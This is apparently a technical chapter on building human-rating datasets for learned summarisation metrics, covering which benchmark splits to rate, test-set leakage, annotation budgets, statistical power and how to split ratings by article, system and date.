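The metric used to choose a version of a model can affect the quality of its summaries. Aharoni and colleagues saved each of their models at the point where ROUGE was highest on XL-Sum's validation articles, and again where their model for detecting unsupported claims gave its highest score. For the summariser trained on filtered data, those points came after 12,000 and 2,200 training steps. Raters later found 46% of the first version's summaries fully attributable and 52% of the second's. Neither metric had been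 trained on ratings of XL-Sum articles. A metric that had been would tend to give higher scores to the version whose summaries resembled the ones raters liked for those articles. The developers might then pick a version that does less well on other articles, and its validation score would be too high.

This is still a much smaller problem than a leak from the test split. Memorized article averages cancel out when developers compare versions on the same articles. Other memorized details can lead developers to choose a worse version, but that hurts only their own results, because the final test uses articles that the metric was not trained on.

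Developers can also avoid the overlap easily by leaving out the rated articles when they choose between versions of a system. *SEAHORSE* takes its articles from GEM, a collection of text-generation benchmarks. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 11,392 validation articles for GEM's copy of the German part of MLSum, and *SEAHORSE* has ratings for 3,359 German MLSum articles. Even if all of the rated articles came from the validation split, 8,033 validation articles would remain. Developers can leave out the rated articles only if the dataset's designer publishes an identifier for each one. The designer of a new dataset can go further and divide the validation split in advance, with one part for ratings and the other for choosing between systems.

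Validation articles also influenced the *SEAHORSE* systems. The team used performance on the validation sets to choose the saved version of every model except the two stopped early. The summaries of validation articles may therefore be slightly better than those of test articles.

### Training articles

Rating training articles leaves both the validation and the test split untouched, and there are many more of them to choose from. German MLSum, for example, has 19 times as many training articles as validation articles. However, most systems were trained on these articles and their references, so they summarise them differently from new ones. The summaries may therefore contain too few of the mistakes that a metric trained on them will later have to detect.

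Summaries of familiar articles scored higher on ROUGE in the fine-tuning comparison described earlier, but human raters might not judge them better. Raters in mFACE found only 31% of XL-Sum's references fully attributable to the article, compared with 44% to 52% of the summaries by the six systems. A system that had memorised such references would repeat details that the article does not contain, and raters would mark it down. Ratings of summaries of familiar articles could therefore be too high for some qualities and too low for others, so a designer could not correct them by subtracting a constant.

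This objection is stronger the more thoroughly the systems have learned the articles. A designer who trains the systems can hold out part of the training split and use those articles for rating. The held-out part then serves as a second validation split, though it leaves less data for training. The objection is also weaker for a large language model that is only prompted, such as the version of PaLM in *SEAHORSE* that received a single example, because it has not been fine-tuned on the benchmark. The articles may still have been in its original training data.

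The comparisons that OpenAI released with *Learning to summarize from human feedback* seem to follow the training-article approach. Raters saw two summaries of a Reddit post and chose the better one. The source dataset, TL;DR, consists of such posts with summaries by the people who wrote them. Every comparison in the release carries one of three labels:

| Label | Use of the posts |
|---|---|
| train | Training |
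| valid1 | Choosing between models during training |
| valid2 | Final evaluation |

The labels belong to the posts, so "train" apparently means posts that the summarisers also learned to write summaries from. OpenAI's researchers set a useful precedent by dividing the validation posts into two groups. They chose models on one group and excluded those posts from the final evaluation. A designer following *SEAHORSE* would instead train a metric on one group and choose systems on the other. No comparison is labelled "test", so TL;DR's test split, which has 6,553 posts according to Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, should still be free of these ratings.

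Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the work openly, and their description makes it possible to follow the posts through each stage:

1. They trained a summariser on 116,722 posts and their reference summaries.
2. They trained a reward model on 92,858 comparisons. For a chosen summary $y_c$ and a rejected summary $y_r$ of the post x, it learned to give the chosen one the higher score r, by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$, where σ turns the difference into a probability.
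3. They trained the summariser further to earn a high reward, again on posts from the first stage.
4. They compared its summaries of validation posts with the references, using GPT-3.5 as the judge.

The first two stages pass through their data only once, which limits how much either model can memorise. In the third stage, the reward model may score summaries of posts it was trained on, and it can then reward wording that raters happened to like for those posts. This might make the training less effective, but it cannot give the summariser an advantage on the validation posts, because neither model was trained on them. If the metric will be used as a training reward, training articles are therefore a better choice than the objection about unrepresentative summaries suggests.

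(The figure of 92,858 does not fit OpenAI's own description, which counts 64,832 comparisons in total. The two counts evidently cover different parts of the release, so anyone who cites the size of this dataset should say which files they counted.)

The separation holds only if developers use the validation split just for choosing settings, and a designer who has validation articles rated cannot assume that others will do so. In the Weights & Biases tutorial, which builds a summariser from the same data, the developers used TL;DR's 6,447 validation posts for reinforcement learning and then chose the final model by its average reward on the same posts. They may have wanted posts that the summariser had not seen, but after it had trained on them, the average reward could not show whether it had overfitted to them. If the reward model had also learned from ratings of those posts, then reward-model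 training, reinforcement learning and model selection would all have used the same posts.

The TL;DR training and validation comparisons differ in their systems as well as their posts. Huang and colleagues counted 47 different pairings of systems in the training comparisons and 241 in the validation comparisons. They attribute the reward model's lower accuracy on validation data to the unfamiliar systems. Since the posts are new as well, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from each change. A designer who wants to know how well a metric handles new articles should have the same systems summarise the articles in every split.

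Part of the release is unsafe to train on. It also contains ratings of CNN/DailyMail summaries, and the example record in OpenAI's description, a report on a footballer's red card, is labeled "test". Anyone who trained a metric on the whole release would probably include test articles from a benchmark unrelated to the main dataset.

### New articles

Articles from outside the benchmark can be rated without using any of its three splits. They take more work, because the designer has to find them, obtain the right to distribute them and run every system on them. They have no references unless someone writes them, and there are no published results to compare the systems with. The articles may also differ from the benchmark's in topic, length or style, which could make a metric trained on them less accurate on the benchmark. In tests of large language models, articles more recent than the models'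 training data have the further advantage that the models cannot have been trained on them.

A designer could do this and still use an existing benchmark, by having a few hundred new articles rated in addition to a larger set from the validation split. GEM's copy of German MLSum similarly includes an extra test set of 5,058 articles on Covid beside the ordinary one. Comparing a metric's accuracy on the new articles and the validation articles would give some idea of how much that accuracy depends on the benchmark's kind of text.

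Articles that are new to a benchmark can still overlap with another rating dataset. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, examined Polaris, Nebula and Spica, three collections of rated image captions that researchers had built one after another from shared images. Within each collection, the training and test sets had little or nothing in common. But Spica's training set contained 68.4% of the ratings in the Polaris test set, nearly always with identical scores, and Polaris's training set contained 43.3% of Spica's test set.

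Zhang and colleagues then retrained two metrics without the duplicates to measure how much the duplicates had improved accuracy. Pearl, a metric trained on Spica, had gained accuracy only on the duplicated test items, as one would expect from memorisation. DENEB, trained on Nebula, had gained less than one point on a scale where perfect agreement is about 100. The errors arise when somebody trains a metric on one collection and tests it on another, which is a natural way to check whether the metric generalises. The duplicates don't invalidate the results that each team reported on its own test set.

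The same could happen with summaries, because *SEAHORSE* and mFACE both draw on XL-Sum. *SEAHORSE*'s training ratings cover validation articles and mFACE's ratings cover test articles, so a metric trained on *SEAHORSE* can be tested on mFACE without any overlap in articles, provided that both teams used the same version of the splits. But training on mFACE may expose a metric to some of the XL-Sum articles in *SEAHORSE*'s test set. If every designer took training ratings from validation articles and test ratings from test articles, metrics trained on one dataset could be tested on another without this risk, at least where the datasets share a source benchmark. Two benchmarks can still put the same story in different splits, which is a real possibility for XSum and XL-Sum because both use BBC news.

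A designer who extends an older rating dataset should also keep each article in its original split. An article from the older test set can go into the new test set, but not into the new training set.

### Matching the articles to the use

The right choice depends mainly on whether anyone will train on the ratings, and on what the resulting metric will do.

| Intended use | Articles for training ratings | Articles for test ratings | Precaution |
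|---|---|---|---|
| Testing metrics only | None | Test articles, or new ones | State that the ratings are not for training, and publish the article identifiers |
| Training a metric that will choose between versions of a system or rerank its outputs | One part of the validation split | Another part of the validation split, or an existing rating dataset with different articles | Choose between systems on validation articles that nobody has rated |
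| Training a metric that will serve as a training reward | Training articles, if the systems have seen them briefly or not at all; otherwise part of the validation split | Validation articles kept out of the reinforcement-learning stage | Have people judge the finished system on test articles |
| Both testing and training metrics | One part of the validation split | Test articles, or new ones | Never add the test ratings to the training data, even for a final release of the metric |

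The last precaution, which is easy to overlook, is not to retrain the metric on all the available ratings after it has passed its test. Developers may be tempted to do this because more data usually helps. With a dataset built like *SEAHORSE*, retraining would add the source benchmarks' test articles to the released metric's training data, while the published test results would describe the earlier version, which was not trained on those articles.

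## Dividing the annotation budget between training and testing

After choosing where the articles will come from, a designer still has to decide how many ratings to collect and how to spread them. The budget has to cover M × N × k ratings, where M is the number of articles, N is the number of systems that summarise each article, and k is the number of ratings per summary. SummEval uses few articles and eight ratings per summary, while SEAHORSE uses many articles and mostly one rating per summary.

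Adding articles makes the result depend less on which ones were sampled. Adding systems gives a metric a wider range of writing to learn from and makes ranking the systems a harder test. Adding ratings per summary reduces the effect of any one rater's habits and mistakes. The best mix differs between training and testing, and for testing it also depends on whether the metric has to rank systems or individual summaries.

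### RoSE, a dataset with two designs

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) used two of these mixes in one dataset, RoSE. As in RealSumm, crowd workers marked which facts from the reference appeared in a system's summary. A summary's score is the share of the reference's facts it contains. One reference, about a collision between two footballers, had nine facts, and a summary with seven of them scored 0.78.

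| Part of RoSE | Articles | Systems | Ratings per summary | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, validation | 1,000 | 8 | 1 | 8,000 |
| CNN/DailyMail, test | 500 | 12 | 3 | 18,000 |
| XSum, test | 500 | 8 | 3 | 12,000 |
| SamSum (dialogues), test | 500 | 8 | 3 | 12,000 |

The team collected the validation part for developers to train metrics on, and the other three parts for testing systems and metrics. They doubled the number of articles in the validation part and dropped the repeated ratings.

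The annotation budget has to cover writing the reference facts as well as judging the summaries. Workers earned between $0.15 and $0.55 per summary at a rate of $12 an hour, which implies that each summary took between 45 seconds and just under three minutes. The researchers wrote the facts themselves, which took about 150 hours for the 2,500 references, or 3.6 minutes each. Each new article adds this writing work, however many systems summarise it.

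Liu and colleagues also measured how many articles it takes to tell two summarisers apart. They repeatedly drew a random sample of articles from the test part and ran a significance test on the scores of two systems. Power is the share of these trials in which the test finds a difference when one exists, and researchers usually aim for 0.80. For systems one to two points apart in ROUGE-1 recall, power was about 0.20 with 100 articles and 0.50 with 500. With the 50 to 100 articles typical of human evaluations, power reached 0.80 only when the systems were more than five points apart.

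A rough calculation suggests how many articles a power of 0.80 would take. Under a normal approximation, power is

$$\Phi\big(d\sqrt{n}-1.96\big)$$

where n is the number of articles, d is the average difference between the systems divided by its standard deviation across articles, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A power of 0.50 with 500 articles means that d√500 = 1.96. A power of 0.80 needs d√n = 2.80, so n ≈ 500 × (2.80/1.96)² ≈ 1,020. The true number is probably higher. The same approximation gives a power of only 0.14 with 100 articles, so the measured power rises more slowly than the formula predicts.

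Few researchers make this calculation. Liu and colleagues surveyed 55 summarisation papers from 2022, of which 39 included a human evaluation. None of the 39 reported a power analysis, and about 93% of the evaluations used 200 articles or fewer.

### Training: many summaries, rated once

When developers fit a metric by minimising squared error, the metric learns the average rating for each kind of text. If one rater is too generous to a repetitive summary and another is too harsh on a similar one, the two errors partly cancel. Rating the same summary a second time also reduces noise, but rating a new summary both reduces noise and adds a new text to the training data.

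This works only if the errors are random. If crowd workers regularly mistake poor style for factual error, as they apparently did with the summary about the palace guard, the metric will learn that mistake under either design. Better instructions or raters would then help more than extra ratings.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan and Lipton, 2017) shows mathematically that, for training classifiers, labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples several times, provided the workers' quality exceeds a threshold. The result applies to models trained with an algorithm that also estimates each worker's reliability. Experiments on two image collections, one with simulated workers and one with real crowd labels, confirmed the algorithm's benefits.

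Additional labels on the same item also quickly become less useful. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) uses three collections of emotion labels to test how well a few people's votes on an item predict the votes of a whole panel. The second additional vote improved the predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first. The researchers also simulated 15 budget settings. Spreading the votes over all items worked better than concentrating them on a smaller set in all 15 settings, and significantly better in 14.

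A designer also has to choose between more articles and more systems per article. The closest evidence comes from search engines, where a query corresponds to an article and the passages that answer it correspond to summaries. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) compares four ways of spending roughly the same number of labels:

- all queries, with one relevant passage each
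- half the queries, with two passages each
- a third of the queries, with three each
- a quarter of the queries, with four each

The model trained on all the queries ranked relevant passages higher than the other models did, and performance fell as the number of passages per query grew. This result applies only partly to metrics, because a metric used to choose between summaries of the same article probably needs to see several summaries of one article during training. RoSE's validation set has eight summaries per article and SEAHORSE has three on average, but no one seems to have compared these numbers directly.

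### Testing: what a second rating is good for

Many designers assume that a test set needs several ratings per summary. For ranking systems, this is usually a poor use of money. Let $\sigma_q^2$ be the variance in the quality of one system's summaries across articles, and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance between raters judging the same summary. If rater errors are independent, the variance of a system's average score is

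$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\sigma_q^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}\right)$$

With a fixed budget of B judgments, M = B/(Nk), and the variance becomes

$$\frac{N}{B}\left(k\,\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2\right)$$

This grows with k, so one rating per summary always gives the most precise averages. The formula does treat every judgment as equally expensive. If each summary also has a fixed cost $c_s$ on top of the cost $c_r$ of a rating, the best number of ratings is

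$$k^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_r}\cdot\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2}}$$

In RoSE's CNN/DailyMail test set, writing the facts took about 0.3 minutes per summary when divided among 12 systems, and each rating took at least 0.75 minutes. If the two variances are equal, k* is at most 0.63, which in practice means one rating. If the researchers' time costs several times as much as the crowd workers', k* can rise above 1.

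Two experiments support the formula. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) simulated repeated evaluations by sampling from nearly 140,000 expert ratings of translations. It measured how often a second evaluation put every pair of systems in the same order as the first, counting only pairs that differed significantly in the first. Rankings were consistently more stable when n documents were rated once than when n/2 documents were rated twice.

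Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, also found that judging each summary once gave more reliable system scores and more statistical power than judging fewer summaries repeatedly at the same cost. Sixty crowd workers per task judged the reference summaries and four systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. The ranking of systems can be reliable even when individual ratings are very noisy. For coherence, rated on a seven-point scale, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.22, but when Steen and Markert split the judgments into halves with no raters or articles in common, the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.96.

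The number of raters also matters, because a rater's tastes do not average out over the summaries they judge. In Steen and Markert's simulations with 100 articles and three ratings per summary, using only three raters in total caused standard tests to detect a nonexistent difference in about 40% of trials, instead of the intended 5%. Riley and colleagues recommend giving all systems' outputs for one document to the same rater, which roughly doubled the stability of their English–German rankings compared with assigning outputs freely. The rater's strictness then cancels out in comparisons within an article, though not in a pooled correlation. This assignment also ties each rater to certain articles, which is another reason to keep all summaries of an article on the same side of a split.

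Repeated ratings are more useful when the test concerns individual summaries. Let $R_1$ be the reliability of a single rating, meaning the expected correlation between two people's ratings of the same summaries. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k ratings:

$$R_k=\frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

Even a metric that predicted true quality perfectly would have a correlation of only $\sqrt{R_k}$ with the average of $k$ ratings, where $R_k$ is the reliability of that average. In the figures from Chaganty and colleagues, summaries vary as much as annotators do, so $R_1$ = 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.71 with one rating, 0.87 with three and 0.95 with ten. RoSE's workers agreed more, with an alpha of 0.76. If we take that as the reliability of one rating, the ceiling is 0.87 with one rating and 0.95 with three.

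The ceiling lowers every metric's expected correlation by the same factor, so it does not favour one metric over another on the same data. But without an estimate of the ceiling, no one can tell whether a correlation of 0.5 reflects a mediocre metric or noisy ratings, and correlations from different datasets are hard to compare. This estimate requires a second rating for at least some of the summaries.

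Some researchers recommend far more ratings per item. According to *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible than spreading the same budget over more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that the best number rises when the analysis tracks each rater's behaviour across items, from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset and from 40 to 100 on DICES, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations. People often disagree about toxicity and safety for good reasons, so a test also has to capture the spread of opinion. Designers who ask for such judgments should not rely on results from translation experts. For most qualities of a summary, the evidence from Riley and from Steen and Markert seems more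 relevant.

### How precise a test will be

The precision of a correlation depends on its size r and on the number of observations n. For Pearson's coefficient, the 95% confidence interval extends on each side by about

$$1.96\,\frac{1-r^2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This simplifies Fisher's method, which converts r to z = arctanh r, adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts the two ends back to correlations. Both assume normally distributed scores and independent observations. Summary ratings usually violate these assumptions, so the results are best used for planning.

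For a system-level correlation, n is the number of systems. If r is 0.7, the half-width of the confidence interval is 0.35 with eight systems, 0.29 with 12 and 0.20 with 25. Adding articles makes each system's average more accurate but leaves n unchanged.

Deutsch and colleagues calculated intervals for existing metrics by resampling both systems and articles. On SummEval, which has 16 systems, the interval for ROUGE-2's system-level Kendall correlation ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 could be misordering anywhere from less than a tenth to more than half of system pairs. On TAC 2008, an older collection with 58 systems but only 48 inputs, the interval was much narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74. The collections differ in other ways, but a further check also points to the number of systems. Deutsch and colleagues calculated 95% intervals on half of SummEval and tested whether the correlation on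 the other half fell inside. It did so 70% of the time when the intervals allowed only for the choice of articles and 81% when they allowed only for the choice of systems, so the choice of systems contributes more of the uncertainty.

Correlations over individual summaries have a much larger n, but summaries of the same article are not independent. Survey statisticians correct for such grouping with the design effect

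$$D=1+(m-1)\rho$$

where m is the number of summaries per article and ρ measures how alike the observations for one article are. Dividing n by D gives the effective number of observations. With eight summaries per article and ρ = 0.2, D is 2.4, so 4,000 summaries of 500 articles are worth about 1,667 independent ones. The same number of summaries spread over 1,000 articles, four for each, would be worth 2,500.

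The formula was made for averages, so it is only a guide for correlations. ρ also depends on the data. In SummEval, the source article explains almost none of the variation in the experts' ratings, which suggests that ρ is near zero. Scores based on facts from a reference probably have a higher ρ, because some references are harder to cover than others.

### Spending 12,000 judgments on a test

Suppose a designer has eight systems and 12,000 judgments for testing. We assume a single rating has a reliability of 0.5, ρ is 0.2, and the metric's correlation with true quality is 0.6. The expected correlation in a test is then 0.6 × √$R_k$.

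| Articles × systems × ratings | Rated summaries | Expected pooled correlation | 95% half-width | Standard error of a system's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 × 8 × 10 | 1,200 | 0.57 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| 500 × 8 × 3 | 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.035 | 0.052 |
| 1,500 × 8 × 1 | 12,000 | 0.42 | 0.023 | 0.037 |

The last column is in standard deviations of true quality. With 500 articles, for example, the pooled half-width is 1.96 × (1 − 0.52²)/√1,667 ≈ 0.035, and the standard error is √((1 + 1/3)/500) ≈ 0.052.

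With single ratings, the metric looks worst, with a correlation of 0.42, but both estimates are the most precise. Dividing each correlation by its ceiling recovers the true value of 0.6 in every row, and the half-widths become 0.062, 0.040 and 0.032. However, a designer with only single ratings cannot estimate the ceiling from the data.

A mixed design largely solves this problem. The designer could collect one rating for each of 10,000 summaries of 1,250 articles and use the remaining 2,000 judgments for second ratings of a random fifth of the summaries. The confidence interval for the corrected correlation would then have a half-width of about 0.040, including the uncertainty about the ceiling. Collecting three ratings for every summary of 500 articles gives about the same half-width, but the mixed design estimates the system averages more precisely, with a standard error of about 0.040.

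### How much training data is enough

The amount of training data a metric needs depends heavily on what it has already learned. Sellam and colleagues tested this on WebNLG, a contest in which systems turn small sets of database facts into sentences. WebNLG provided 4,677 sentence pairs, from nine systems and 223 inputs, each rated separately for meaning, grammar and fluency. The researchers used between 0% and about 50% of the pairs for training, and split the data by system in some runs and by input in others.

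BERT without extra pre-training needed about a third of the data (roughly 1,560 rated pairs) to beat the older metrics on most tasks, and it still did worse than they did at judging meaning when the test systems were new. The version pre-trained on artificial sentence pairs was competitive with only 836 rated pairs. A version that had also learned from translation ratings did about as well as BERTScore without any WebNLG ratings.

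The translation results fit this pattern. With 5,360 rated translations for training, the artificial pairs raised Kendall's tau by up to 0.074. In the two later years, which had 9,492 and 147,691 rated translations, they raised it by at most 0.021. Sellam and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the training sets.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues made a similar comparison for summaries, using RoSE, in *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (2023). They trained a BERT-based metric on the 8,000 single ratings in RoSE's validation part and tested it on the three test parts. They also pre-trained some versions on scores that a slower program had assigned to machine-written summaries. The table gives within-article Kendall correlations.

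| Metric | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | SamSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.468 | 0.293 | 0.439 |
| Trained on human ratings only | 0.493 | 0.299 | 0.445 |
| Trained on machine scores only | 0.558 | 0.307 | 0.472 |
| Machine scores, then human ratings | 0.564 | 0.319 | 0.474 |

Training on the human ratings alone improved on ROUGE-1 by 0.025 on CNN/DailyMail, but adding them after pre-training gained only 0.006. The pre-training also relied on human work, because the program that produced the machine scores had learned to extract facts from the ones that people wrote for RoSE. Each reference broken into facts may therefore have been more useful than the eight ratings based on it.

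More ratings of the same kind would probably not have helped much on other kinds of text. The final metric's lead over ROUGE-1 shrank from 0.096 on CNN/DailyMail to 0.026 on XSum and 0.035 on SamSum. A designer who wants a metric for several kinds of text should probably spend part of the training budget on each.

The system-level results, by contrast, barely distinguish the metrics. On CNN/DailyMail, the metric trained only on human ratings had a correlation of 0.909, and the final metric had 0.879. Twelve systems form 66 pairs, so this gap is equivalent to one pair ranked in the wrong order.

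These results suggest that a pre-trained metric may need only a few thousand ratings, which leaves much of a 12,000-judgment budget for testing. The next table divides that budget under the earlier assumptions of eight systems, one rating per training summary and three per test summary.

| Judgments for training | Training articles | Judgments for testing | Test articles | 95% half-width in the test |
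|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 375 | 9,000 | 375 | 0.040 |
| 6,000 | 750 | 6,000 | 250 | 0.050 |
| 9,000 | 1,125 | 3,000 | 125 | 0.070 |

An even split is a reasonable default. Developers can move towards the first row if their metric was already trained on ratings of similar texts, but may need the last row if they start from a language model with no such training. The half-widths apply to a single metric's correlation. Comparing two metrics on the same summaries is more precise, because much of the noise affects both. In the CNN/DailyMail part of RoSE, with 6,000 summaries and three ratings of each, the gain of 0.025 over ROUGE-1 was statistically significant.

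### Choosing which items to rate

Designers can also save money by rating only the most informative items. If every system writes nearly the same summary of a short weather report, rating all of them reveals little about which system is better. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (Zouhar, Cui and Sachan, 2025) compares several ways of choosing items from existing translation and summarisation data. Some methods prioritise inputs on which a metric's scores vary most between systems, or on which the outputs differ most in wording or meaning. The paper also tests item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each item is and how well it separates strong from weak candidates.

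On translations, choosing items to annotate by output diversity worked best, and choosing by the average or variance of a metric's scores was only slightly better than choosing at random. Overall, selection needed about 70% as many human annotations as random sampling to produce the same system ranking. When the outputs do not exist yet, a model can predict from the input alone how useful an item will be, provided the new items resemble those it was trained on.

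Another approach is to decide during the evaluation which systems to rate more. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) first rate every system on a few items. They then choose the next system to rate at random, with probability proportional to 1/rank in the current ranking. With eight systems, the top-ranked system would get about 37% of the later ratings and the lowest-ranked under 5%. They prove that this method is optimal under certain assumptions when mistakes near the top of the ranking matter most. In simulations on translation data, it ranked the top systems better than equal allocation did.

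Both methods are designed for ranking systems, and they can harm a dataset meant for metrics. Giving most of the ratings to the leading systems leaves a metric with few bad summaries to learn from. *SEAHORSE* deliberately included poor systems. Selecting test articles on which systems differ strongly also makes the metric's task easier than it will be in use. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that this happened in RealSumm, whose articles Bhandari and colleagues chose by metric scores. Metrics generally correlate better with human ratings there than on SummEval, whose articles are a random sample. Selecting articles is therefore safer for the training data, where a designer can favour articles with diverse summaries as long as all systems stay represented. The test articles should be a random sample of the texts on which people will use the metric.

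## Splitting by article, system and date

A developer using existing ratings cannot change which articles people rated, but can choose which ratings to train on and which to hold out. The easiest method is to shuffle the rated summaries and set aside a fifth for testing. In a dataset like SummEval, where 16 systems summarised the same 100 articles, every article in the resulting test set will almost certainly also appear in the training set.

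Each test summary has 15 relatives about the same article. The article is missing from the training data only if all 15 have also ended up in the test, and each of them does so with a probability of 0.2. The chance is therefore

$$0.2^{15}\approx 3.3\times 10^{-11}$$

or about one in 30 billion. The chance of meeting a new system is smaller still, because each summary has 99 relatives by the same system. This is the kind of split under which a metric in the earlier invented example could reach a correlation of 0.66 without reading the summaries.

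Datasets with fewer summaries per article do only slightly better. SEAHORSE has three per article on average. With exactly three, if a random split put 80% of summaries in training, 1 − 0.2² = 96% of test summaries would share their article with at least one training summary.

### Four ways to divide 1,600 summaries

| Split | Training | Test | Unused | What the test result applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
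| Random | 1,280 | 320 | 0 | More summaries of the same articles by the same systems |
| 80 articles against 20 | 1,280 | 320 | 0 | New articles, known systems |
| 12 systems against 4 | 1,200 | 400 | 0 | New systems, known articles |
| Both at once | 960 | 80 | 560 | New systems on new articles |

Splitting by article leaves as many training summaries as a random split. The test is somewhat less precise, because its 320 summaries cover only 20 articles. Developers can make up for this by repeating the split five times, holding out a different fifth of the articles each time. The result applies when someone uses the metric to monitor a system already in the dataset as it summarises new articles.

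Splitting by system suits a benchmark in which every new system summarises the same fixed articles. The organiser will use the metric on summaries of those articles, so testing it on them is fair. But if developers tune their systems with that metric, information about the test articles can leak into the systems.

Most people who train a metric want to use it on future systems and unfamiliar articles, which calls for keeping both apart. This is expensive because in a complete grid all the summaries are connected. System A's summary of article 1 shares an article with system B's summary of article 1, which shares a system with system B's summary of article 2. The only way to cut these links is to leave some summaries out:

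| | 12 known systems | 4 new systems |
|---|---|---|
| 80 known articles | 960 (training) | 320 |
| 20 new articles | 240 | 80 (test) |

A developer can still use the 560 summaries in the other two cells for diagnosis, by scoring them with the same metric and comparing the results. If the correlation with human ratings is much higher on the 240 summaries than on the 80, the metric may be relying on the style of the systems it was trained on, or the four new systems may be harder to judge.

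A second copy of the metric can help to tell these explanations apart. The developer trains it on 60 of the 80 articles with all 16 systems, which again makes 960 summaries, and tests both copies on the same 80 summaries. Any difference in their results therefore can't come from the difficulty of the test summaries. If the second copy does better, it is probably because it learned from ratings of the four systems, since training on fewer articles should have put it at a disadvantage.

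Four test systems form only six pairs, which is too few for a system-level correlation. Rotating the test groups also helps here. With five groups of articles and four groups of systems, 20 training runs are enough to score every summary once with a metric trained on neither its article nor its system. The developer should calculate the correlation within each run and average the results, because scores from the 20 metrics may not be on the same scale.

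Holding out the four newest systems comes closer to future use than holding out four at random. Versions of the same model should stay on the same side of the split, since they may write almost the same summaries. Holding out one of mFACE's six related systems, for example, would have left the other five in the training set.

### What has to stay together

A grouping unit is a set of data that must stay together on one side of a split. For summaries, the unit is usually the article with all its summaries and its reference. For translation, the document is a better unit than the sentence, because neighbouring sentences share names and terms. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024) splits about 25,000 rated translations of biomedical texts by document.

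A split that appears careful can fail if it uses the wrong unit. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a dataset for a program that judges how urgent a case is from a patient's message in Kinyarwanda. The labels are degrees of urgency, not quality scores, but the splitting problem is the same. A generator turned 184 symptom phrases into a million rows by adding greetings, times and closing lines, and each row took its label from its phrase.

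Bayizere held out whole "families" of rows, but a phrase could occur in more than one family. Two checks found no identical rows and no shared families across the split. Yet all 114,321 evaluation rows contained a phrase that was also in the training data, so a model could get the label right by memorizing the phrase. The splitting program had recorded this 100% overlap from the beginning, in a field that nobody read.

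For the second version of the dataset, Bayizere kept each phrase on the same side of the split as any phrase that contained it. But most symptoms had one phrase for the patient and another, with the same label, for a relative speaking about the patient. Comparing the texts put these two phrases in separate groups for 60 of 61 symptoms. In one published example, their word overlap is 0.40, below the 0.85 threshold of the dataset's near-duplicate filter. The solution was to use the authoring records to identify which phrases belonged together.

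Rating datasets can have hidden links of this kind. An English how-to guide and its Spanish version share almost no words, so only the website's records show that they are the same guide.

Another mistake is to train on the training set from one split and test on the test set from another split of the same data. In the first version of KinyaMed, 89.2% of the rows in one split's evaluation set appeared word for word in the other split's training set. The SummEval splits above also overlap. The article split's training data contains 80 summaries by each of the four systems held out in the system split, so it includes 320 of the system split's 400 test summaries.

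These cases suggest the following procedure for ratings that someone has already collected:

1. Decide what the metric will be used for, and choose the split whose test matches that use.
2. List everything that two records could share, such as the article, a translation of it, the reference, the system or the rater. Use the collection records first and text comparison second.
3. Put all records that share the chosen unit into one group. If two groups have anything of that kind in common, merge them.
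4. Assign whole groups to training or test at random, separately for each language and source dataset. Divide the training side into training and validation data by the same rule.
5. For every item on the list, count how many test records have a match in training. Check the items that did not determine the split too.
6. Publish the identifiers on each side, the overlap counts, and the number of distinct articles and systems in the test.

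A dataset often has far fewer distinct items than rows. The second version of KinyaMed had 17,942 evaluation rows built from nine phrases, and Bayizere's acceptance check returned no verdict because nine phrases were too few.

### Published splits

Sellam and colleagues applied the grouping rule within BLEURT's training data. They set aside 10% of the records for validation, or 5% for the largest training set, and no validation record shared its source sentence with a training record. They tested the metric on the validation data every 1,500 training steps and kept the version that did best. If the training and validation records had shared sources, memorising them could have raised the validation score, and the team might have kept a version that had trained for too long. The test results would still have been sound, because the test data came from a later year.

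Sellam, Pu and colleagues (2020) describe a multilingual version in *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English*. They report drawing 10% of the records uniformly for validation and do not mention keeping records with the same source together. They first trained on ratings from 2015 to 2018 and used 2019 to choose settings. They then retrained on all five years, about 506,000 sentence pairs, and entered the result in the 2020 contest. Retraining on all the ratings was safe here because the contest tested the retrained metric on later data.

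Metrics trained without human ratings also need separate training and test articles. In *Unsupervised Reference-Free Summary Quality Evaluation via Contrastive Learning*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2020) trained a metric to score reference summaries above damaged copies, for instance with words deleted or shuffled. They tested it on rated summaries from Newsroom and CNN/DailyMail, and excluded from training every reference that appeared in the test data. Otherwise the metric could have learned a test article's reference as an example of a good summary, and might then have favoured system summaries with similar wording.

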